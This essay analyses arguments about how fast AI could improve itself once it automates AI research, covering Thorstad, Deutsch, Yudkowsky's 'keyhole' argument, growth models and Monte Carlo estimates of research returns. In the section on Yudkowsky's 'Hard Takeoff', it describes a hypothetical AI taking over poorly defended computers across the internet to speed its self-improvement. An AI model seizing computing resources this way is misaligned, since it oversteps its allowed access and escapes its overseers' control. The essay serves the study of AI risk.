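Thorstad also answers Bostrom's reasons for expecting improvement to be easy once AI reaches human level. Bostrom imagines that the first such AI might be a computer copy of a human brain, which would be very hard to make but might be much easier to improve. According to a second *Summary* of the paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad accepts that the difficulty would probably drop at that point but sees no reason to think it would stay low long enough. Bostrom also suggests that an AI could gain a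 great deal by absorbing far more data. Thorstad finds this plausible, but points out that humanity collectively has that knowledge already and has made only limited progress with it.

All of these are claims about how hard future improvements will be and how much they will achieve. Thorstad's case works only if we can know something about both. Unpredictability therefore does not support his case, and total unpredictability would defeat it, because his reasons for expecting discovery to slow down would then be no better than Good's reasons for expecting it to speed up.

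The right default is also unclear. World output has usually grown by a few percent a year, and compared with that, any AI takeoff looks extraordinary. But AI software has been improving much faster. If its efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated for 2025, a thirtyfold improvement takes about two and a half years. Someone who takes that pace as the default should expect a gradual takeoff and require special evidence for either an explosion or a stall.

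A follower of Deutsch can't comfortably use any default of this kind, because Deutsch rejects inferring the future from the past. He told Walker that the future is "never like the past". If he is right, centuries of slow change are no reason to expect change to stay slow.

Even a successful argument from the burden of proof might not rule out a fast takeoff. Thorstad doubts that growth will keep accelerating for long, but Forethought's example with *r* at 0.7 showed that a takeoff can be fast even if progress slows throughout.

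### The argument from luck

A second attempt to break the symmetry appeals to the role of chance in discovery. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, which led to penicillin. A cleverer bacteriologist with a clean dish would not have made that discovery. Alexander Kruel argued in 2011 that because discovery depends on luck, greater intelligence adds little to it.

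Suppose that Kruel is entirely right about intelligence, so that a smarter researcher is no more likely to succeed than a dull one. Suppose also that each attempt has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of doubling the efficiency of AI software. The first doubling takes about a thousand attempts, or six months of work by the AI researchers. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so the next thousand attempts take three months, and the thousand after that take six weeks. The periods will vary with luck, but on average each is half as long as the last.

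Pure luck with constant odds therefore produces an explosion. To prevent one, the odds of success have to fall by at least half with each doubling, or something other than the number of researchers, such as scarce equipment, has to limit the number of attempts. Either may well happen, but an argument for slow progress on those grounds depends on returns rather than on unpredictability itself.

More attempts also make luck matter less. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a laboratory that makes 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while one that makes 10,000 is almost certain to.

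### Limits on prediction

A third argument is that the world's unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence made this argument in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Kaj Sotala quotes him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Lawrence writes that when we forecast a series of measurements, uncertainty grows quickly as we look further ahead. Beyond some point "things become too misty to compute", and more computing power doesn't help. He concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

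A simple weather model shows how such a limit works. Suppose small errors in measuring today's weather double every day, and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast is good for ten days. Measuring ten times as accurately adds only a little over three days. Extending the forecast to twenty days requires measurements a thousand times as accurate.

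Unpredictability gives this argument some support, unlike the arguments from luck and the burden of proof. When errors multiply, predicting each further day takes more resources than the last, so forecasting has diminishing returns. But a takeoff depends on returns to AI research, so Lawrence must also assume that AI research requires long-range forecasts of this kind and that people are already close to the limit of prediction. If that limit were far above human ability, there would still be plenty of room for a takeoff. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

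An article in The Conversation bases a version of the argument on quantum physics. Nobody can say exactly when a particular unstable atom will decay, so the article argues that the universe is unpredictable below a certain level of detail and that a growing intelligence would eventually stop improving. Such a limit is compatible with any takeoff speed, because it might lie just above human intelligence or a million times beyond it. The article also says that scientists can estimate how long a given amount of an unstable element will take to decay, so the overall rate is predictable, as it was in Fermi's reactor.

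### Trial and error, and how long each trial takes

Lawrence's first extra premise is doubtful because discovery doesn't require foresight. Evolution produced eyes and brains without predicting anything. Scientists do somewhat better than blind variation, but they still propose ideas without knowing which will survive. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch describes science as guessing at explanations and then criticising and testing them. An AI system could improve its software the same way, by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping whatever helps.

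This reply removes an obstacle to a fast takeoff, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would be fast. Evolution needed more than three billion years to get from microbes to people. If a lock has 10,000 possible codes, someone who tries one every five seconds will open it within fourteen hours, and a machine that tries a thousand a second will need at most ten seconds. If the lock accepts only one attempt a day, the search could take 27 years. Nobody can foresee the code in any of these cases, and the times differ because of how long each attempt takes.

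Deutsch's own remarks about a runaway AI are mostly about how the need for experiments limits the growth of knowledge. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that the world restricts how quickly anyone can gain knowledge, since a clinical trial takes time however clever the people running it are. Deutsch agrees, and calls the runaway part of the scenario one of the least plausible, because an AI that wanted better hardware would have to do experiments, which take time no matter how fast it thinks.

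This is a good argument about hardware. Suppose a new chip takes nine months of thinking and three months of manufacturing and testing. If the thinking became instantaneous, each chip would still take three months, so progress could be at most four times as fast. The argument is weaker for software, because a computer can test many changes to a program in minutes or hours. But some software ideas need a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and those runs would slow an AI researcher much as they slow a human.

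In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch had argued against the singularity on different grounds. He holds that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand, so there can be no superhuman mind. Machines can only give the existing kind of thinking more speed and memory. Readers quote the passage in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022). Häggström answers that by the same reasoning he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

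Deutsch's concession matters more for takeoff speed than his conclusion does. One commenter quotes a passage from the website of Elliot Temple, a philosopher who accepts that minds are universal in this way. According to the passage, an AI with a thousand times a brain's computing power would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem. Forethought makes much the same assumption in its toy model, where better software lets the same chips run more researchers. An intelligence explosion needs a rapidly growing supply of research, which a growing number of merely human-level minds could provide.

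People who share Deutsch's general outlook disagree about how much it would help to think faster. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* reproduces a discussion between podcast co-hosts Masrani and Ben Chugg. Masrani uses the example of finding out why people sleep. A machine could generate and simulate hypotheses very quickly, but someone would then have to recruit participants, build apparatus and ship materials across oceans. Since a person with a supercomputer can already run the simulations, he sees little difference between that person and the AI that others fear.

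Chugg agrees that experiments are the ultimate bottleneck, but thinks that most creative work still happens in human heads at human speed. If someone copied the Earth and gave everyone on the copy a brain that ran at the speed of light, he would expect the two societies to diverge rapidly. The blog's author sides with Chugg, arguing that an AI that had absorbed every book ever written could think productively for a very long time before it needed another experiment. All three draw on Popper's account of how knowledge grows, but they disagree about speed because they disagree about how much useful thinking can be done between experiments.

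## The argument that ignorance makes a gradual takeoff unlikely

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or explode, because very few laws of discovery would let it improve at a pace people could follow. If he is right, not knowing which law holds is a reason to doubt a gradual takeoff, even if unpredictability counts equally against forecasts of an explosion and forecasts of diminishing returns.

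### Petering out or exploding

Yudkowsky starts with compound interest. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds receives an amount that grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like the second investor, because it uses its gains to improve whatever produces them.

Human researchers have made roughly exponential progress while their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if progress followed the same curve once the researchers were improving too. His example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. He writes that "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" when the improving computers were doing the research.

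He therefore expects a self-improving system either to run out of useful improvements quickly or to go "FOOM", his word for an intelligence explosion. To do neither, it would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" to get through what he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole". He compares inventing such a law to telling a fairy tale, in which one might as well add bumps in all the right places so that takeoff stays gentle even when the AI gets new hardware.

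*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this passage a canonical explanation of the view that AI progress will be discontinuous. It suggests comparing the passage with a more recent essay, *What failure looks like*, to see why the claim that views on AI risk have changed completely since 2008 is intuitively appealing. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects several later versions of the argument. In one, Yudkowsky discusses the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, so he thought it improbable that the program would be almost exactly as good as Sedol on that day. He would have been most surprised if the winner had taken only three of the five games; AlphaGo won four.

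The match fits his claim that AI passes through the human range quickly, but Go is a single skill. Research requires many skills, and AI systems may reach human level in some of them years before they do in others.

The wiki page also quotes Yudkowsky saying that he is tempted to think history has already ruled out the keyhole. That claim depends on evidence about past improvements made by evolution and human thought. The argument in *Hard Takeoff* is more ambitious in one respect, since it is supposed to work even for someone who doesn't know what the returns to self-improvement will be.

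### An asteroid and its target

In the same essay, Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe anyone can calculate the course of a hard takeoff. He expects real life to include sudden jumps, bottlenecks, windfalls and new insights, and the feedback loop to magnify even small irregularities. A commenter called Phil asked whether this was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen". Phil argued that if Yudkowsky can't make quantitative predictions, he can't say that an explosion might take an hour or a day but not six months.

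Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is hard, but it is much easier to estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit Earth. If that region is small, we can call a collision unlikely even if we don't know the asteroid's path. He made the same point about temperature. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, so a place chosen at random would probably kill us. He thinks people treat the timescales they are used to as if there were no others.

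Yudkowsky is right that someone who doesn't know the path can still give a probability, but the size of the target isn't enough to determine it. In December 2004, astronomers briefly gave Apophis a chance of nearly 3 percent of hitting Earth in 2029. Earth is tiny compared with the solar system, but their measurements had already narrowed the asteroid's path to a fairly thin band that included Earth. Later measurements ruled out the collision. A similar estimate for takeoff needs the width of the keyhole and some idea of how widely the possible paths are spread, and *Hard Takeoff* gives neither.

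A commenter on *Why AI May Not FOOM*, a later reply to Yudkowsky, thinks Yudkowsky meant only that we have no reason, before looking at evidence, to expect a self-improving AI to advance slowly enough for people to react. That may well be true, but having no reason to expect a gradual takeoff doesn't make one unlikely.

Phil had another objection, which I think Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't meet.

 

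An AI's progress will start at a human pace, because people will do all the work on it at first, perhaps for many years, and it will depend on them to build its parts for some time after that. So a gradual takeoff may well happen, though it would be very unlikely if the starting point were random.

*Hard Takeoff* describes one way an AI might suddenly leave the human timescale. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many. He suggests that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. That would cut fifty years to five, which is still gradual. But he expects each later improvement to have more effect because it would run on more machines, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

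### Steady, smooth and gradual

Robin Hanson, an economist, debated takeoff with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, like farming or industry, with each invention making others possible over decades or centuries.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that claimed it would soon be able to enter and dominate most industries. The possible gain is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so he asked what would convince anyone that the company had such a chance. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of brains.

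Hanson's question starts from a different list of possibilities. Yudkowsky considers the mathematical laws that self-improvement might follow and finds that few of them give a gradual takeoff. If we instead consider companies with ambitious plans, we find that hardly any have taken over the world economy. An explosion looks fairly likely from the first list and absurd from the second, though neither list requires knowing what anyone will discover next.

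Christiano also expects a slow takeoff, and says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he doesn't feel he really understands the opposing view. His definition of "slow", a four-year doubling of the world economy before a one-year doubling, doesn't require growth to pass through Yudkowsky's keyhole. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, takeoff would be slow by this definition even though growth was accelerating sharply. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that growth won't stay exponential and still expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

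The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, when he answered readers' questions in the 2019 thread *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He says the "fake mathematical models" he makes of AI progress mostly come out continuous, but he sometimes feels that something has to "click" before a system can be smart in some important way. He finds Christiano's arguments persuasive when he talks to Christiano, and his colleagues' arguments somewhat persuasive when he talks to them. He says he feels very confused overall.

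The wiki page suggests Shlegeris's answer as a possible counterargument to Yudkowsky. But a continuous curve can still rise a thousandfold in a few months, so Shlegeris's models count against a sudden leap more than against a short takeoff.

### How wide is the keyhole?

A simple mathematical model can help us estimate how wide a range of conditions would produce a gradual takeoff. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose its percentage growth rate is proportional to *S*^φ (phi). If φ is zero, each doubling of *S* takes as long as the last. Doublings get faster if φ is positive and slower if it is negative.

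In general, each doubling takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also requires 2^(1−φ) times as much research as the one before. The exponent φ is positive when *r* is above 1 and negative when *r* is below 1. If *r* is constant, φ is exactly 1 − 1/*r*.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the takeoff consists of ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If *q* = 2^(−φ), the takeoff lasts 4 × (1 − *q*^10) ÷ (1 − *q*) months, or 40 months when φ is zero. The four months and the ten doublings are assumptions, so the figures that follow are illustrations rather than forecasts.

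| φ | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Type of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 6 hours | 8 months | fast |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 5 days | 13 months | gradual |
| 0 | 2 times | 4 months | 40 months | gradual |
| −0.5 | 2.8 times | 7.5 years | 25 years | stall |
| −1 | 4 times | 171 years | 341 years | stall |

The takeoff lasts between one and ten years if φ is between about −0.30 and 0.57. This means each doubling has to take between about 1.35 and 2.5 times as much research as the last. The corresponding range for *r* is about 0.77 to 2.3, so a takeoff of this length doesn't require *r* to fall within a very narrow range.

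Yudkowsky's "exactly right" law keeps progress exactly exponential, with φ at zero. But a takeoff can be gradual without a constant growth rate, as long as the rate doesn't rise or fall too much before the takeoff finishes.

This range of φ doesn't disappear if takeoff includes more doublings. Even if the doublings never ended, the model would reach infinite efficiency in one to ten years for any φ between about 0.05 and 0.58.

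Yudkowsky could answer that some of these takeoffs would not feel gradual. When φ is 0.5, the first five doublings take eleven months and the last five take two. After most of a year of manageable progress, people would see the software become thirty times as efficient in about two months.

*Why AI May Not FOOM* makes the opposite complaint about Yudkowsky's mathematics. He describes a whole chain of equations folding in on itself, but the only equation he gives for the closed loop is ordinary exponential growth. Rabbit populations and bank balances also grow exponentially, usually slowly enough for people to keep up.

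The essay then considers a more elaborate version, in which an AI has both thinking ability and knowledge about how to think, and each grows in proportion to both. For many settings, this produces a very sharp takeoff. For example, if the two quantities start equal and grow equally fast, each grows in proportion to its own square, which means that φ is 1. Two modest-looking feedbacks can therefore combine into a fast takeoff, which supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that closing the loop would change the curve.

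### Where the window lies

The range of φ that gives a gradual takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes one month instead of four, ten doublings at a steady pace take ten months, so takeoff is fast even when φ is zero. Takeoff is then gradual only if φ is between about −0.60 and −0.06, which means progress has to slow down. If the first doubling takes a year, the model can't produce a fast takeoff, because even instantaneous later doublings can't bring the total below a year. Every φ of zero or more then gives a gradual takeoff.

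Phil's objection is therefore serious. If AI's takeoff begins at a slow enough human pace, acceleration may bring it into the gradual range instead of past it.

*Why AI May Not FOOM* gives an extreme example of a slow start. In 2080, after eighty years of research, an AI becomes as good as all the world's AI researchers together and begins adding one year's worth of research each year. Since it has eighty years' worth to build on, its software improves by a little over 1 percent a year and takes more than fifty years to double. Ten doublings at that rate would take more than five centuries. But this assumes that the quality of software is proportional to the years people have spent on it, and Forethought's estimate of six months per doubling in 2025 suggests a much faster starting pace.

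There may also be a limit on how much the loop can speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the generation time, its term for how long an AI takes to go around the loop once and produce an improved AI. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model may take seconds, training a better model months, and designing a new kind of chip-making machine decades. According to the paper, these times are very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing.

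Suppose that each round takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency. If the first doubling takes four months, nine more take at least nine months, so takeoff lasts at least thirteen months however high φ is. All the cases that would have been fast become gradual. This result depends on the limit on each round's gains as well as the minimum time, because without that limit a single round could improve the software far more than twofold.

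### How ignorance squeezes the middle

To get probabilities from the model, we need to say how likely each value of φ is. If the first doubling again takes four months and every value of φ between −1 and 1 is equally likely, a gradual takeoff is the most likely outcome at 43 percent, followed by a stall at 35 percent and a fast takeoff at 21 percent. (The figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

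If every value between −5 and 5 is equally likely instead, the chances become 44 percent for a fast takeoff, 9 percent for a gradual one and 47 percent for a stall. The gradual window is as wide as before but makes up a much smaller share of the range. That share approaches zero as the range widens.

The sound part of Yudkowsky's argument is that great uncertainty about φ makes a gradual takeoff unlikely. But that uncertainty doesn't determine whether a fast takeoff or a stall is more likely. The two come out nearly equal here only because the range for φ is centred on zero.

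The range also includes some very strange possibilities, such as a φ of 5, where each doubling takes only one-sixteenth as much research as the last, and a φ of −5, where each takes 64 times as much. Whenever φ is above 1, improvements get easier to find as research goes on. Someone who is confident that this won't happen, but has no other opinion, might spread the probability evenly from −5 to 1. The chances are then 7 percent for a fast takeoff, 14 percent for a gradual one and 78 percent for a stall. A gradual takeoff is still unlikely, but a fast one is now even less likely.

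Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because an exponent picked at random would almost never have exactly the right value. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this conclusion comes largely from assuming that growth follows a power of capability. For example, each AI researcher's productivity might instead rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Growth would then accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any finite time, which no value of φ allows. The paper grants that few formulas behave this way when improvement is continuous, but it considers such growth the default when improvement comes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short.

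The result also depends on how we measure ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable measure and linear on another. Our model has a similar problem. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software lets it complete tasks four times as long. Task length then grows as the square of efficiency, and its φ is half the φ for efficiency. If we spread the probability evenly from −1 to 1 for task length's φ instead of efficiency's, the chance of a gradual takeoff falls from 43 percent to 22 percent, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

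### The principle of indifference

These calculations all use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. The principle works well for a die that looks the same on every side, but the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that it can give conflicting probabilities for quantities that vary continuously.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example. In it, we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance is one-half. But we could equally well say that each face has an area of up to 4 square centimetres. A cube with 1-centimetre sides has faces of 1 square centimetre, so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is one-quarter. If all volumes up to 8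 cubic centimetres are equally likely, it is one-eighth. These answers all follow from the same principle and the same ignorance, but they can't all be right.

We face the same choice with takeoff. We can spread the probability evenly over *r*, the duration of takeoff, its average speed, or the logarithm of its duration. The last option makes a takeoff of one to ten years as likely as one of ten to a hundred years. In the last three rows of this table, we assume that ten doublings take between 4 months and 100 years.

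| Quantity treated as equally likely throughout its range | Fast | Gradual | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, from 0 to 4 | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| Duration | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Average speed, in doublings per year | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Logarithm of duration | 19% | 40% | 40% |

A takeoff's duration and speed describe the same thing, since ten doublings in two years is an average of five doublings a year. Yet someone who treats all durations as equally likely should be almost certain that a fast takeoff won't happen, while someone who treats all speeds as equally likely should expect one.

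Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of duration treats every doubling alike, so it gives the same answer whether we start from duration or speed. It also suits someone who doesn't know whether to think in weeks or decades. But the answer still depends on the shortest and longest durations we allow. If takeoff could last anywhere from a day to 100 years, the chance of a fast takeoff rises from 19 to 56 percent, and a gradual takeoff and a stall get 22 percent each.

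This is the most persuasive form of Yudkowsky's argument. If plausible takeoffs last anywhere from minutes to millennia, one to ten years is a small part of the range, because it spans only a factor of ten. But such a wide range is hard to justify. Someone who includes takeoffs of a few minutes assumes that AI research doesn't need long experiments, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Summarizing the uncertainty with an average can also favor one side unnoticed. Suppose φ is equally likely to be 0.5, 0 or −0.5, so takeoff lasts 13 months, 40 months or 25 years. The average duration is almost ten years, mostly because of the slowest case. The average speed is a little over four doublings a year, mostly because of the fastest case, and ten doublings at that speed would take less than two and a half years. A skeptic could quote the average duration and someone worried about an explosion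 could quote the average speed, even though they agree on the probabilities.

### Declining to choose one distribution

A person who finds all these choices arbitrary doesn't have to pick one. Philosophers and statisticians have developed theories of imprecise probability, in which a state of belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example shows why this might be reasonable. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a red ball is one-third, but the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two-thirds. The principle of indifference would make it one-third as well, but that hides the difference between knowing how many balls of a given color there are and not knowing.

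For takeoff, the set might include all the distributions considered so far for a first doubling of four months. The probability would then range from 1 to 67 percent for a fast takeoff, from 9 to 43 percent for a gradual one, and from 3 to 90 percent for a stall. These ranges overlap so much that the person can't say which outcome is most likely. The claim that ignorance makes gradual takeoff unlikely holds for only some of these distributions.

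Such a person can still make some decisions. Suppose a government is considering a precaution that is worth its cost only if the chance of a fast takeoff is more than 5 percent. The precaution is worthwhile under most of the distributions in the set, but not under the one that treats all durations as equally likely. If it were cheap enough to be worthwhile at a chance of half a percent, it would be worthwhile under every distribution, and the government wouldn't need to choose between them. When the distributions lead to different decisions, the government needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

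Imprecise probability fits the strongest version of the unpredictability premise better than a fifty-fifty guess does. Deutsch would presumably reject both, since he denies that probabilities apply to such questions at all. The drawback of imprecise probability is that if nobody has any basis for odds on the pace of discovery, there seems to be no reason to exclude any distribution, and the chance of each kind of takeoff ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

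Evidence can't narrow a set that wide. Suppose we exclude no opinion about a coin's chance of heads, however firmly held. After a thousand tosses with 500 heads, most of these opinions will put the chance of heads on the next toss near one-half. But some were so firmly fixed at 99 percent that a thousand tosses hardly change them, and others were just as firmly fixed at 1 percent, so the set is as wide as it was before the tosses.

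The same would happen with takeoff. A person who excluded no distributions would learn nothing from measurements of AI research, even if efficiency had doubled ten times, each time faster than the last. To learn from such evidence, they would first have to rule out some distributions, for reasons based on what we already know about research.

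## Growth models that treat the returns to AI research as unknown

The record of AI research so far lets us exclude some distributions. Economists and AI researchers have used it to estimate *r*, then calculated how quickly AI would improve for every value they consider plausible. Their ranges are far narrower than they would be if we knew nothing about *r*, but they still include values on both sides of 1.

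### Estimating *r* from past research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast research effort grew with how fast software efficiency improved. When a field's workforce has doubled every year for some time, the total research done so far also doubles about every year. In that case, *r* was 1 if efficiency doubled every year over the same period, and 2 if it quadrupled every year.

The research group Epoch AI made such estimates for several kinds of software. In computer vision (image recognition), training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. The efficiency of finished programs doubled 0.8 times in chess, 1.1 times in linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits), and 1.6 times for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and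 Houlden (2025) start from the vision estimate because they consider its data the best. They left out Epoch's preliminary figure for language models, which was somewhat higher, because they considered it too speculative.

Language models have a shorter history. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth differ a great deal, partly because some cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The sixfold estimate in the table comes from Epoch and is cited in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). Cunningham and his coauthors collected the others. The last column is based on the assumption that research effort tripled each year.

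| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 |
| 6 times | Performance across many benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, but not all staff do research. If research effort only doubled each year, every *r* in the table would be about 1.6 times as high.

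Efficiency is hard to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually work out how much extra computing power should have improved a model, then attribute the rest of the improvement to better software. Any error in estimating computing power therefore causes an error in estimating efficiency, and good data on computing power has been scarce since 2024.

The gains from better software and bigger computers may also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which an AI's capability equals its computing power multiplied by either its computing power or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling the quality of the algorithms alone leaves it at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. Someone who had only seen them double together would credit the algorithms with half the progress,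 and would expect far too much from AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

Real algorithms seem to fit this pattern, since the measured gains are larger for big models than for small ones. But researchers may have favored algorithms that suit big computers because they kept getting bigger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many exist.

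### Forethought's five corrections

In their March 2025 Forethought paper, which contains the toy model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast and how large the resulting intelligence explosion would be. They made five corrections to Epoch's estimate of 1.4 so that it applied to a world where AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

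They ended with a median of 1.2 for *r* and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 (a third of the median to three times it). They spread probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, so *r* is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The last column below applies the same threefold margin after every correction.

| Correction | Median *r* | Chance that *r* is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Epoch's estimate for vision) | 1.4 | 65% |
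| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 97% |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 | 100% |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Researchers get no bigger computers to design for | 1.7 | 74% |
| Returns worsen as software improves | 1.2 | 58% |

Only the first row comes directly from a measurement of research and its results, though some of the corrections also use data. Davidson and Houlden multiplied *r* by 2 to allow for greater capability, choosing a value between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. To account for the fixed size of computers, they multiplied *r* by 9/16, because efficiency doubled every 16 months in an OpenAI study that measured progress toward a fixed level of performance, compared with every 9 months in Epoch's data.

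The final correction assumes that *r* falls in a straight line to zero as software approaches its limits, which they estimate are about ten tenfold improvements away. They chose this assumption because it is simple, and they say it could be badly wrong in either direction.

The median ends up close to where it started because large corrections upward and downward nearly cancel. If we leave out only the doubling for greater capability, the median ends at 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the chance that *r* is above 1 falls to 27 percent. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimate, which ignores gains in capability, is between 1 and 2, but they didn't apply the last three corrections to it. Their 60 percent chance of acceleration therefore depends much more on their judgment about the corrections than on Epoch's data.

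### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden's Monte Carlo simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with thirty equally able AI researchers, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person. Each of its many runs picks four numbers at random from the ranges below and calculates how long each doubling of software takes.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
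|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves at the start | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They found about a 60 percent chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make at least ten years' worth. The chances of the same progress within four months were about 40 and 10 percent. A year's worth of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the part that came from more computing power. For example, AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years.

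The simulation differs from the earlier doubling model mainly in its fourth input, *p*, which reflects how much adding researchers speeds up the work. Twice as many researchers don't make progress twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers for experiments. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1.2, it takes about 97 percent as long, so progress speeds up only gradually.

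By their measure, software has recently doubled about every three months. The measure treats a gain in capability as equal to the extra copies of the AI that would be just as useful. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would need 24 doublings to match three years of overall progress. The next table shows how long those doublings would take with *p* at 0.3 if *r* stayed constant and software never approached a limit.

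| *r* | Starts 2 times faster | Starts 8 times faster | Starts 32 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 608 years | 152 years | 38 years |
| 0.8 | 5.8 years | 17 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 6 months | 7 weeks |
| 3.6 | 10 months | 11 weeks | 3 weeks |

As in Forethought's earlier examples, the starting pace can matter more than whether *r* is above or below 1. Three years' worth of progress takes four months if *r* is 0.8 and progress starts 32 times faster, but two years if *r* is 1.2 and progress starts only twice as fast.

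The evidence for the size of this jump is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed how much such AI systems would speed up overall progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden converted the average to a tenfold speedup for software. The five researchers' estimates of the separate sources of the speedup implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15, but its inputs were Davidson and Houlden's own medians. They chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious, because weaker AI systems might already have found the easy improvements.

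Another influential assumption is that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. In the model, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research input tenfold when computing power stays fixed. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were one-half and everything else stayed the same, no amount of extra thinking could more than double research input. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

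The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden first guessed that human learning is between a hundred and a million times more efficient than training the first AI that could automate research. They then multiplied together guesses for different ways AI could surpass the brain, such as learning from better data. This gave a further improvement of 10^4 to 10^14 times, but they lowered the top figure to 10^10 in case they had counted some gains twice.

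Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI won't make thirty years of progress in one year unless someone finds a radically new approach. But no run of their simulation could have shown otherwise, because they had capped the available progress at 16 years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year also depends on the inputs, and it rose from 17 to 32 percent in a version where AI takes over research gradually. They think it rose because they used a higher *r* and more distant limits in that version.

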